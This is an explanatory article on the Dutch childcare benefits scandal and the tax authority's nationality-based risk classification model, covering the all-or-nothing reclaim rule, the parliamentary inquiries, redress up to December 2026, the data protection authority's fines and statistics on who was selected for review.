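# The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the SyRI welfare-fraud ruling

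## How parents were treated as fraudsters and the government fell

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), which ran from about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of families who received childcare benefit as fraudsters and reclaimed large sums from them. The government resigned over it in January 2021. In a separate case, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind System Risk Indication (SyRI), a scheme for linking government data to detect welfare fraud, in February 2020. SyRI did not select the parents in the benefits scandal.

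The Benefits Office (Belastingdienst/Toeslagen) was at the centre of the scandal. It was the part of the tax authority that granted, paid, checked and reclaimed childcare benefit, and it became a separate agency, Dienst Toeslagen, on 1 January 2021. From 2013 the office used a self-learning risk classification model to pick applications for manual review, but much of the damage did not depend on the algorithm. Under the office's reading of the law, officials could take away a whole year's benefit over a few hundred euros, and the highest court in such cases allowed this until October 2019.

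### A benefit paid in advance

The Childcare Act (Wet kinderopvang), which took effect in 2005, was meant to make it easier to combine work and care. Parents buy care from a registered nursery or childminder, and the state refunds part of the price, with a larger share going to parents with lower incomes. A second law, the Awir (the general act on income-dependent schemes), sets out the procedures for childcare benefit and for the benefits that help with rent, health insurance and the cost of raising children.

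A parent applies with an estimate of the year's income, the hours of care and the price, and the Benefits Office pays an advance based on these figures. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount from what the parent actually earned and the care they bought, then pays any shortfall or reclaims any excess. The parent is responsible for the figures throughout. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), the final report of the inquiry into fraud policy by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, judged the Awir to be an accumulation of wrong choices, a law designed for mass processing with too little protection for the individual.

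Reclaims are therefore a normal part of the system. In March 2013 the Benefits Office had 1.2 billion euros in reclaims outstanding, for benefit years going back to 2006. About 8 per cent of this, some 95 million euros, involved fraud or improper use, according to figures the state secretary for finance sent to parliament that year. The rest came from routine corrections, for instance when someone had misjudged their income.

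Of the households on childcare benefit, 71 per cent receive no other benefit, mostly because they earn too much for one. The 9 per cent who receive all four benefits have the lowest incomes. The office could recover a childcare debt by withholding the other benefits, so the families who relied most on benefits had the most to lose from a single disputed year.

### How mistakes came to count as fraud

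The scheme soon cost more than forecast, especially for care by childminders. The government responded with fraud control and, in 2010, an amended Childcare Act. After 2011 policy became stricter across all of social security. A fraud act that took effect in 2013 raised the fine for failing to report a change of circumstances from 10 per cent to a maximum of 100 per cent, on top of repayment. The act covered social security payments such as unemployment benefit and defined fraud as any culpable breach of the duty to inform. The Tweede Kamer committee later said that policy had failed to distinguish mistakes from fraud, which it limited to deliberate unlawful use of a benefit.

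In the spring of 2013 a television programme reported on the "Bulgarian fraud", in which gangs brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed rent and healthcare benefits in their names and sent them home. Childcare benefit was not involved, but the gangs exploited the fact that all the benefits were paid first and checked afterwards. The government had a bill before parliament by 17 September, and the new act was in force on 1 January 2014. It brought closer supervision, wider powers to fine and prosecute, and stronger means of collection. The committee thought the episode typical of how politicians and the media together reacted to incidents.

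Fraud estimates from the time were rough and gave little support for the alarm. In 2013, the accountancy firm PwC estimated that all fraud in the country came to at least 11 billion euros a year, of which 153 million was social security fraud. A year later, Statistics Netherlands estimated 4.6 billion and 135 million. Nobody kept regular figures on fraud with benefits like childcare benefit. After years of budget cuts, government bodies still drew up business cases that used the expected proceeds from recovered payments to justify searching for more fraud. The Tweede Kamer committee concluded that they went looking for extra cases even where there were none.

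The tax authority set up a team against organised fraud, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), in 2013. The idea was that organised benefit fraud needs a facilitator, someone who arranges claims for others, and that investigators should start with the facilitator. In childcare, the suspected facilitators were mostly childminder agencies. Once the team suspected an agency, the Benefits Office could stop paying the agency's clients as a group, and only then ask each parent for contracts, invoices and proof of payment.

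This approach makes some sense for finding a crooked agency but not for judging parents, because an agency's bookkeeping is weak evidence of what any one customer knew or did. A mother with a genuine contract whose child really went to the childminder became a suspect because of the agency she had chosen, and she had to clear herself while the agency kept billing her. An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner examined the best-known of these investigations in 2019 and called the office's attitude institutional bias.

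### The all-or-nothing rule

The all-or-nothing rule made the demand for proof more harmful, because a parent with a gap in the paperwork lost the entire benefit and not just the amount of the gap. The Benefits Office read the Childcare Act to mean that a parent who could not show payment of the full cost of care had no right to any benefit for that year. It read article 26 of the Awir, which governs the recovery of advances, to mean that it had to reclaim the entire sum whatever the consequences.

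Suppose a year of care costs 10,000 euros and the benefit is 9,000, leaving the parent to pay 1,000. The parent has paid the childminder 9,700 in all, so 300 euros of the parent's share is still unpaid.

| | Strict rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cost paid | 97%, so the condition fails | 97% |
| Benefit due | 0 | 97% of 9,000 = 8,730 |
| Reclaim | 9,000 | 270 |

The strict reclaim is more than thirty times the proportional one, and thirty times the sum that the parent failed to pay. It also bears no relation to anything the parent gained, because the 9,000 euros went to the childminder for care that the child received. The parent must come up with that amount again. If the office reopened several years at once, the parent could owe several times as much.

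Courts applied the same reading of the law when parents went to court. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld it for years. On 23 October 2019 the Division ruled instead that the office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and had to weigh the parent's interests before reclaiming the full amount. The wording of the law had already allowed this, which is one reason later inquiries blamed others as well as the tax authority.

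### The label that closed off repayment plans

The Benefits Office offered parents a standard repayment plan of 24 monthly instalments, which in the example above means 375 euros a month. Parents who could not afford that could get a personal plan with instalments based on their means, but not if the office had found intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*) on their part. As the Raad van State (2026) explains in *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*, the label could also block an out-of-court debt settlement. Parents with large reclaims could therefore be denied the personal plan they needed, even though their only fault might be a missing receipt.

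One family's accounts, which came before the district court of The Hague in 2026, show how such debts grew. The mother received childcare benefit for eleven years. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) reports that for eight of those years, 2007 and 2011 to 2017, the Benefits Office reclaimed the benefit, set it off against other benefits or did not pay it out, to a total of more than 200,000 euros. She lost her home twice. The court described a snowball effect in which the office recovered old debts from new childcare benefit and from the money for rent, healthcare and the children, so each reclaim made the next year's bills harder to pay. The court called the case exceptional even within the scandal, so the family is not typical, but the mechanism that increased its debts was general.

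Children in some of the families also went into care. A government letter of September 2026, published on the parliamentary documents site 1848.nl as *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), describes how state interventions accumulated in these young people's lives, beginning with the wrongful reclaims. It follows up *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice"), a report by a committee under Mariëtte Hamer, to which the government responded in June 2025. It is difficult to establish how far debt led to a particular placement, since families in trouble often have more than one problem. Parents wanted an answer for each case but have not had one. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that parents and children were angry to learn that a promised reassessment of all the placement files would not go ahead for the time being.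 Among them was a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family.

### How the affair came to light

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, made the first official finding against the Benefits Office. His report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, covered 232 families whose benefit the office had stopped after a CAF investigation of a childminder agency in Eindhoven. He found that the office had acted without sufficient grounds and then left the parents in uncertainty for far too long. He called the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended apologies and compensation.

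In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Benefits Office, had already warned in a memo that the office was in the wrong in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of redress.

The ombudsman's report changed little at first. The pressure came from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, who published a series of disclosures in 2018 and 2019, and from two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party, who repeatedly requested documents. In the autumn of 2019 the Raad van State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule and Donner's committee published its report. In December, parents who had asked to see their files received pages of blacked-out text.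 The state secretary for finance, Menno Snel, resigned that month.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and on 15 January 2021 prime minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned. An election was already due two months later. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election, and formed his next government in January 2022.

### What the two inquiries rested on and whom they blamed

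The 2020 committee was able to establish what had happened through a light form of inquiry. In November it questioned ministers, former ministers and senior officials in public and under oath. It also used documents from the ministries, and it reported within weeks. The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in its handling of childcare benefit. It blamed the tax authority, the legislature and the administrative courts equally, because parents who had made a mistake in their applications had stood no chance of securing their rights.

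The Tweede Kamer's second committee investigated why it had happened, beginning work in February 2022 and reporting in 2024. As a full parliamentary inquiry, it had the power to demand confidential material, which it used to obtain internal advice, minutes and e-mails from the Benefits Office and from the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. It spoke privately with people who had been directly involved, then called some of them to public hearings. Its scope did not include municipalities or the compensation of parents.

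The parliamentary committee's main conclusion was that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law. Cabinet and parliament had failed, the executive had acted unlawfully, and the courts had ignored distressing cases they knew about. The committee severely criticised parliament, finding that a majority had passed bad laws and then neglected to fix them, and that members of parliament and journalists had helped to drive the hard line on fraud.

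The committee's members were investigating their own parliament, so they had an interest in the outcome. They dealt with this in part by commissioning the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam to study thirty years of political and public debate from open sources, and the committee's verdict does not seem lenient. The inquiry also had a more practical limit, because it looked for causes more than culprits. The committee acknowledged that it could not tell individual parents why the state had treated them in particular so harshly, though many had asked it this.

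The committee also warned that the patterns behind the scandal persist and that it could happen again tomorrow.

### Redress in December 2026

About 69,500 parents registered for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023. This is more than the number of victims, because it includes everyone who came forward. A special office assesses whether the state wronged each of them. Those it recognises as victims receive at least 30,000 euros, an amount the government announced in December 2020, and there is a separate scheme for their debts. In her February progress report to parliament, Palmen (2026) also lists support from municipalities and arrangements for children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

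Nearly all the full assessments and debt applications had been completed before January 2026, according to the progress letter for January to June 2026, which 1848.nl published as *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The remaining work concerns additional damage, meaning losses beyond the standard compensation, such as ill health. In January 2025 a committee under Chris van Dam, who had also chaired the 2020 inquiry, advised the government to reduce the procedures for compensating these losses to two, both using the same scale of fixed amounts. In a March letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government said it had adopted the advice, with an individual calculation for complicated cases.

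One route is Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation started by Princess Laurentien that settles claims on the basis of a parent's own story. The other is MijnHerstel, an online government desk. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three times as long. Four out of five parents still choose SGH, Dagblad010 reported in *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), and the queue has formed there.

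The government wants every parent entitled to extra compensation to have a proposal by the end of 2027. In September 2026, SGH was settling around 300 claims a month. Palmen told parliament that it needed to settle at least 675 a month and appointed a task force, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Over the fifteen months from October 2026, the lower rate comes to 4,500 claims and the higher to about 10,100. By mid-October the target was already expected to slip, and Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost some 200 million euros, as Dagblad010 reported in *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). A bill sent to parliament that month is meant to clarify the steps, deadlines and support that parents can expect from municipalities, Enneking (2026) writes in *Kabinet wil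 regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, but it does not add capacity at SGH.

The courts have no effective way left to speed up decisions on parents' compensation. About 16,000 parents are waiting for a decision on their actual damage, and in mid-August the Benefits Office was handling 2,770 of those applications. *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026) summarises two rulings of 2 December, in which the Division held that it could not set a realistic general deadline because the office could not say how long a case takes. The Division therefore applies the statutory deadline of two weeks, which it knows to be unrealistic. Until 3 June 2027 the office owes no penalty for missing that deadline, because the Division was certain that a penalty would not make it decide faster. A lower court, Midden-Nederland, had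 ruled otherwise in July out of concern for the parents' legal protection. The Division accepted that concern but is keeping to its position for now.

A week earlier, on 25 November, the same court had ruled on a case about the "intent or gross negligence" label. Parents who were wrongly given this label can claim a payment. The office had refused to pay one woman because its systems showed no label, and she replied that she could not check this. The Raad van State decided that the office need not hand over its whole collection file, but must do more than state that there was no label. If the file contains nothing about any repayment plan, the office has to explain which systems it searched and how. It has ten weeks to make a new decision in her case.

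Also on 25 November, the district court of The Hague ruled in the case of the family that had lost its home twice. The three children had sued the State for their own damage. The State argued that it had accepted liability only towards the mother, and that the children had already received a payment under a statutory scheme (8,000 euros for two of them and 6,000 for the third). Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* sets out the reasoning, largely in the court's words. The court accepted part of the defence, because the rules that the State broke in reclaiming the benefit protect the parent who applies for it, and breaking them does not in itself make the State liable to her children. But it held the State liable under an unwritten duty of care. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges the government to weigh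 a child's interests in every decision that affects the child. The court found that these children depended on the family income, that the State could foresee what eight years of reclaims would do to that income, and that it had taken too little account of the children.

The court stressed that the ruling does not make the State liable to every child in the scandal. It is an interim judgment, and the amount is still undecided. Other problems in the family also appear to have harmed the children, which makes the State's share difficult to isolate. The court will therefore hold a hearing on how to proceed, and it has urged the parties to settle. Van Arendonk reported the next day that, according to a spokesperson for Palmen, the ministry was studying the judgment. On 3 December three members of parliament put questions to Palmen about both rulings of 25 November (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti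 (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

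## What the tax authority's own records show about nationality

In April 2017 the Dutch data protection authority (Dutch DPA) received a tip that the Benefits Office kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants in spreadsheets and probably checked applicants without Dutch nationality more often. The Dutch DPA asked the tax authority about this. The tax authority replied in July that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to pick applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the Benefits Office admitted that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete.

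The Dutch DPA (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) then collected its own evidence and published it in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Its inspectors visited the office in Utrecht in April 2019 and in The Hague in January 2020. They questioned the director and current and former staff, examined the live systems, and demanded documents, including eight of the risk classification model's scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019. On the first visit, they opened the payment system and found a person recorded as having both Dutch and Turkish nationality.

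Staff created these records for their own use, which makes them better evidence than the authority's letters, but the records have gaps. Nobody documented the model's training before March 2016, and one employee deleted his queries on applicants' nationality, citing the new European privacy rules.

### How the model chose applications

Much of what is known about how the model worked comes from letters that the finance ministry sent to parliament after Amnesty International published a critical report in October 2021. In the first, dated 26 November, the ministry said that the office had used the model for childcare benefit and rent benefit from April 2013 to November 2019 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The aim was to catch mistakes before the office paid out, so that people would not face large reclaims later.

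Staff and data analysts first proposed indicators that, in their experience, were associated with errors. The indicators for childcare benefit included the type of care, the distance between home and childcare, income, benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. Staff and analysts then fed the model thousands of applications that reviewers had already found correct or incorrect. The model used these to calculate which indicators separated the two groups, at what threshold (a distance of 10 kilometres, for instance), and how much weight each should have. A small parental contribution was often associated with errors, so it added a lot to the score, while other values lowered it. The method relied on correlation, and Ministerie van Financiën (2021) acknowledged in a second letter, dated 8 December, that nobody had established beforehand whether any indicator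 had a causal link with errors.

Each month, before payment, the model gave every draft decision a score from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Accounts differ on the cut-off for review. An employee told the Dutch DPA that the 100 applications with the highest scores went to reviewers. The office had told the National Ombudsman that in principle it reviewed every application above 0.8, then the highest-scoring ones below that. According to the ministry, the number depended on how many reviewers were available, so there may never have been a fixed cut-off. The office excluded applications that it had recently checked or that were already under objection.

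The reviewer saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This kept the score from influencing the reviewer's judgement, but the reviewer also could not ask the parent about whatever had prompted the selection. Instead, the reviewer checked the application against the legal conditions and asked for documents, sometimes covering a long period.

During the review, a new applicant could go without the benefit for one month or sometimes several, while an existing recipient kept the old amount without the increase they had requested. If the documents did not arrive, or the office failed to record them properly, it wrongly corrected the benefit. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent could lose the entire benefit over a small fault. The model determined who had to go through this review, but not whether they were entitled to the benefit.

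### Learning from past suspicion

The model was trained on an unrepresentative set of applicants. Staff built it in 2013 using checked and corrected cases from the predecessor of the FSV, the tax authority's register of fraud signals. Later they added applications that the model itself had selected. They also added the results for people on a "supervision list", who for a long time had every application or change sent to a reviewer.

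Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten applicants is not Dutch, and that Dutch and non-Dutch applicants make mistakes equally often. If officials are quicker to report non-Dutch people, these might make up three in ten of the incorrect examples but only one in ten of the correct ones. The model would then raise the score for foreign nationality, and more non-Dutch applicants would go to review. Reviewers who applied the all-or-nothing rule would mark some of their applications incorrect over minor gaps, and the model would receive these as new incorrect examples.

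Staff also included random samples over the years. These work against such a loop because they show how often people make mistakes when they are not selected on suspicion. The ministry did not say in its letters what share of the examples came from these samples. The reviews also found correct applications from non-Dutch people, which the ministry said gradually reduced the weight of nationality. The ministry still concluded that it could not rule out bias in how the model had worked and in how the office had used it.

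### The nationality indicator

The nationality indicator was set to yes for applicants with Dutch nationality and no for everyone else. The ministry gave two reasons for including it. One was the "Bulgarian fraud", which came to light while staff were developing the model but did not involve childcare benefit. The other was staff's experience that people without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled to apply and made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, he accepted that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but said they could be in effect.

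Dual nationality did not raise the score. The model counted a person with Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch and scored them exactly like someone with Dutch nationality alone. It counted a person with Swedish and British nationality as non-Dutch, and took no account of which foreign nationality an applicant had. People often assume that dual nationality raised the score, which is understandable because the office stored and looked up second nationalities for other purposes.

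The surviving documents show the nationality indicator in use from March 2016. The tax authority says it used the indicator from 2013, which fits the reasons for including it, but the Dutch DPA could not check this and based its findings on the later date. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator is worth either 8 or −1 points. The nine-point gap is hard to interpret in isolation because the model used dozens of indicators. The director told the Dutch DPA that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk score but could not produce a high score without other indicators.

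In October 2018 the office removed the indicator from the childcare benefit model because retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors. The tax authority attributed the loss of predictive value to better public information and a better application form. The office kept the indicator for rent benefit until April 2019 because it still had a little predictive value there. The office based both decisions on the statistics, and the legal objection came later.

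The Dutch DPA examined what the indicator measured by comparing it with the benefit's eligibility rules. Applicants without Dutch nationality must live in the Netherlands lawfully. Citizens of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland meet this condition once they register with a Dutch municipality, and most others need a valid residence permit.

| Applicant | Entitled, if other conditions are met | Nationality indicator |
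|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without another nationality | Yes | Does not raise the score |
| EU or similar, registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Raises the score |
| EU or similar, not registered | No | Raises the score |
| Other nationality, with a valid permit | Yes | Raises the score |
| Other nationality, without a valid permit | No | Raises the score |

A Polish mother registered in Utrecht had the same right to the benefit as her Dutch neighbour, but the tax authority scored her application as riskier. It never used an indicator that combined nationality with registration or a permit, which would have separated people who were entitled to the benefit from those who were not.

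The model also took in information about origin through the age of a person's citizen service number, the personal number used in dealings with the Dutch government. In April 2022 Ministerie van Financiën (2022) disclosed that this indicator could be linked to nationality. According to the office's own data protection assessment, the indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. People who move to the country get a number when they register, so a recent number can point to a recent arrival. A naturalised immigrant could therefore still stand out, even though the nationality indicator treated them as Dutch. The ministry told the Dutch DPA about the link on 20 April 2022, almost two years after the investigation had ended.

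### Lists and queries outside the model

Until January 2014, the population register recorded the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and the Benefits Office copied them into its payment system. That system covered the whole population, including people who had never applied for a benefit. The office kept the old entries after the register stopped recording this information. In May 2018, the system still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality, and the tax authority could not work out how many of them were Dutch applicants for childcare benefit. By January 2020, well into a clean-up, 110,000 remained, of whom 3,400 had applied for it. These figures do not show that officials used the data against the people listed.

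Officials used nationality in their search for organised fraud. In July 2013 an employee ordered a monthly count of applications by nationality to spot sudden increases. When CAF, the team against organised fraud, received a tip about a childcare provider, staff ran a query on the parents involved and often summarised their nationalities in a table. They believed a homogeneous group could be a sign of organised abuse. The query template included nationality whether or not it mattered to the case. Staff ran 213 such queries between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019.

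The Dutch DPA found no evidence in the queries or summaries that nationality had ever helped to detect fraud. It also read the minutes of the meetings where staff decided on next steps, from March 2018 to April 2019, and saw no sign that nationality had influenced those decisions. The minutes count in the office's favour only for that period, because staff took none before 2018.

In two cases in early 2014, the Benefits Office requested data on an entire nationality. The first case began with false claims for charitable donations in income tax returns. The returns covered 120 to 150 people and came from a single internet address, which officials traced to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Officials suspected that these people were being exploited, not that they were committing the fraud. The office still asked for data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality, including dual nationals, who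 had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. The results included 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit, at least 40 times the number of people covered by the suspect returns.

The Dutch DPA could not find out why the office had made its query so broad. In its summary, the office said it had found no clear link between nationality and abuse and thought a connection with the neighbourhood more likely. The tax authority later called the query disproportionate. It also said that it had not investigated these applicants further, but the Dutch DPA could not confirm this.

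The second query followed a tip from the fiscal investigation service that two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again. The office requested data on all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. An evaluation that the tax authority handed over in June 2020 listed 246 of them, about two thirds, as risky and recorded a decision to send them a *baliebrief*, or "counter letter".

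Officials also consulted the model's risk scores in fraud investigations. The tax authority had told the Dutch DPA that CAF used the scores to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications, and this had been public since July 2020. In December 2021 the ministry still told parliament that CAF investigations had not involved the model, and it corrected the statement only in April 2022. It also said then that the office had used the scores to select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies and in inquiries into terrorist financing. As with the wrong answer of 2017, the authority could have checked the statement against its own files.

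### Why the Dutch DPA found discrimination

The Dutch DPA applied two tests from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and from the Dutch act that preceded it. A public body may process personal data only if it needs the data for its public task, and the processing must be fair, which rules out discrimination.

The Dutch DPA accepted that the Benefits Office must know an applicant's nationality to decide whether they are entitled to the benefit. But Dutch nationality is enough by itself, so the office did not need to keep a Dutch person's second nationality. The DPA found the nationality indicator unnecessary because the office could have used a less intrusive version that took account of registration and residence permits. It also found that neither the law nor the results showed any need to use nationality in the fraud queries, and the tax authority conceded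 that it had gone too far.

The Dutch DPA tested for discrimination by asking whether the office had treated comparable people differently, whether this had disadvantaged some of them, and whether there was a reasonable and objective justification. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were comparable. The disadvantage was non-Dutch applicants' greater chance of a manual review, so the finding did not depend on how many people had lost money. The office had to justify the difference in treatment and could not. The Dutch DPA judged the Ghanaian and Bulgarian queries more strictly because each had singled out one nationality. Only very weighty reasons could have justified these queries, which the DPA called extremely improper.

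Staff had included the nationality indicator because non-Dutch applicants seemed to make more mistakes. The Dutch DPA found the indicator discriminatory without testing whether they did, so its finding does not establish whether the indicator was ever accurate. The law did not require the DPA to test this, because the burden of proof lay with the office.

The Dutch DPA did not establish race discrimination, reasoning that nationality is a legal status that does not in itself reveal ethnic origin. It also found no evidence that the office had meant to distinguish by race or could have foreseen that it would. It reached this view before the ministry drew its attention to the age of the citizen service number.

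In December 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the minister of finance, who is legally responsible for the tax authority's data, a total of 2.75 million euros. The fine covered three violations:

- keeping the dual nationalities of Dutch citizens, from at least January 2016 to June 2020;
- using nationality for the indicator in the model, from at least March 2016 to October 2018;
- using nationality to detect organised fraud, from at least January 2016 to February 2019.

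The queries on Ghanaian and Bulgarian nationals date from 2014, before any of these periods.

### The register of fraud signals

The tax authority received a larger fine for the FSV. Staff at the Benefits Office's fraud desk chose by hand which signals to enter in this register. They also added about half of the people they registered to the supervision list, and the ministry could not explain why some were added and others were not. The register had no automatic link to the model, and people the model selected were not automatically entered. According to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for 'unprecedented' GDPR violation*, the register held data on 270,000 people. Other parts of the tax authority used it too, so this is not a count of parents with childcare benefit.

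The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the tax authority a total of 3.7 million euros on 7 April 2022. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) held that the use of the register had broken the law from November 2013 to February 2020. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's privacy regulators work together, lists six violations in *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*. The largest fine, 1 million euros, was for processing the data without a legal basis. The tax authority had also failed to define the register's purpose in advance and had kept incorrect and outdated information in it (750,000 euros each). The remaining fines were for poor security (500,000), for waiting more than a year to ask the internal privacy supervisor for advice (450,000) and for storing the data far too long (250,000).

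The Tweede Kamer committee examined both the model and the register in its 2024 inquiry. It concluded that structural failings in this kind of risk-based supervision had put certain groups under suspicion more often, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

### A successor for rent benefit

The Benefits Office stopped running the risk classification model in November 2019, when it needed the reviewers for a backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the model did not meet GDPR requirements. For the successor, staff decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. They chose fixed criteria without variable weights, and the reviewer knows why an application was selected and tells the applicant. The office tested this approach on 500 rent benefit applications in a pilot that began in 2021.

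After a second pilot, state secretary Palmen announced in May 2025 that Dienst Toeslagen would start using the model on 1 June. *Ingebruikname van het selectiemodel IGB-Huur* (Palmen-Schlangen, 2025) describes its two selection criteria. The model selects applicants who own the home for which they claim rent benefit, and applicants who share an address with someone they have a relationship with but have left off the application. Both criteria directly affect entitlement to rent benefit, and neither involves nationality. Before the launch, the agency carried out a human rights assessment, a privacy analysis and a statistical test for bias, and checked the criteria against random samples. The announcement does not cover childcare benefit.

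## What the statistics show about who was checked and who was harmed

The tax authority's records show that officials used nationality, but not how many people this affected or how badly. Several organisations have since counted who was checked and what happened to them. Their counts cover different groups, and none separates the effect of the risk classification model from the effects of everything else the Benefits Office did.

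### The 1,000 highest scores

In November 2019 the Benefits Office answered questions from Donner's committee about the people the model picked out. It compared the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit in an arbitrary month of 2019 with all the others. The finance ministry reprinted the results in April 2022 in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

| | 1,000 highest scores | All others |
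|---|---|---|
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| Household income under 20,000 euros | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| No Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| At least three children in care | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| Lives more than 10 km from the childcare | 3.8% | 0.9% |

The model had no indicator for place of residence, yet people from the largest cities were more than twice as common among those with high scores. By 2019 the office had removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model, but applicants without Dutch nationality were still almost five times as common among those with the highest scores. Other indicators, such as income, must have accounted for these differences.

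The list covers a single month and shows people's scores, not whether they were reviewed. While the model was in use, reviewers handled fewer than 400 childcare applications a month on average, so many of these 1,000 people probably never had a review.

### Who went to review

For its 2022 analysis, the ministry identified the applications that staff had reviewed after the model selected them. It compared about 22,000 childcare cases from 2015 to 2019 with everyone who was receiving the benefit in the middle of each year. It could not include 2013 or 2014 because the data were incomplete.

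The reviewed group had an average household income of 20,956 euros, against 70,426 for all recipients. Nineteen per cent received social assistance, against 2 per cent of all recipients, and 23 per cent had a partner, against 86 per cent. They owed the office an average of 5,588 euros, more than nine times the average for all recipients. Twenty-one per cent did not have Dutch nationality, against 4 per cent of all recipients. The typical person under review was therefore a Dutch single parent with a low income.

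These averages do not show whether a Polish single mother on 20,000 euros was more likely to be selected than a Dutch single mother on the same income. To find out, the ministry would have had to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with the same income and household type. It said it could not isolate any indicator's effect, because the model weighed the indicators in combination and the weights kept changing. It also argued that changing one characteristic would not have moved most people out of the group, since their other characteristics also raised their scores. This is plausible for someone with a very high score, but less so for someone just above the cut-off. The ministry did not rescore old applications without the nationality indicator.

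The ministry said part of the pattern arose because people with low incomes receive the largest amounts and are therefore most at risk of having to repay a large sum.

### Checks, labels and registrations by origin

The Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), the Dutch equality body, studied everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) or 2018 (664,036). It published the results in September 2022 as *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. Its researchers analysed the data on the Benefits Office's laptops, and the office checked their code.

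The Institute classed people as of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or if their citizen service number showed that they had come to the Netherlands after 1989. It classed everyone else as of Dutch origin. This definition of foreign origin is broader than the model's nationality indicator, which treated dual nationals as Dutch, but it still leaves out some people with a migration background, such as a Surinamese family with only Dutch nationality that arrived in the 1970s.

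The Institute expressed the differences as odds ratios. In 2014 the model selected 2.69 per cent of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33 per cent of those of Dutch origin. The odds of selection are the share selected divided by the share not selected, which gives 2.69/97.31 for the first group and 0.33/99.67 for the second. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 8.3.

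| | Dutch origin, 2014 | Foreign origin, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by the model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection for a high benefit | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF investigation | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | ended |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Registration in the FSV | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 | 3.90 |

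An odds ratio is close to "how many times as often" for rare events like these, but it exaggerates for common ones. The Institute reported that, across all forms of checking, people of foreign origin were selected 2.19 times as often in 2014, but the percentages (21.38% against 11.03%) give a ratio of 1.94. Most of these checks took place at the final settlement of the benefit, where the difference was smallest.

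One of the office's selection rules was to check people who received a large benefit. This apparently neutral rule did not use nationality or learn from past cases, but it still selected people of foreign origin several times as often as others.

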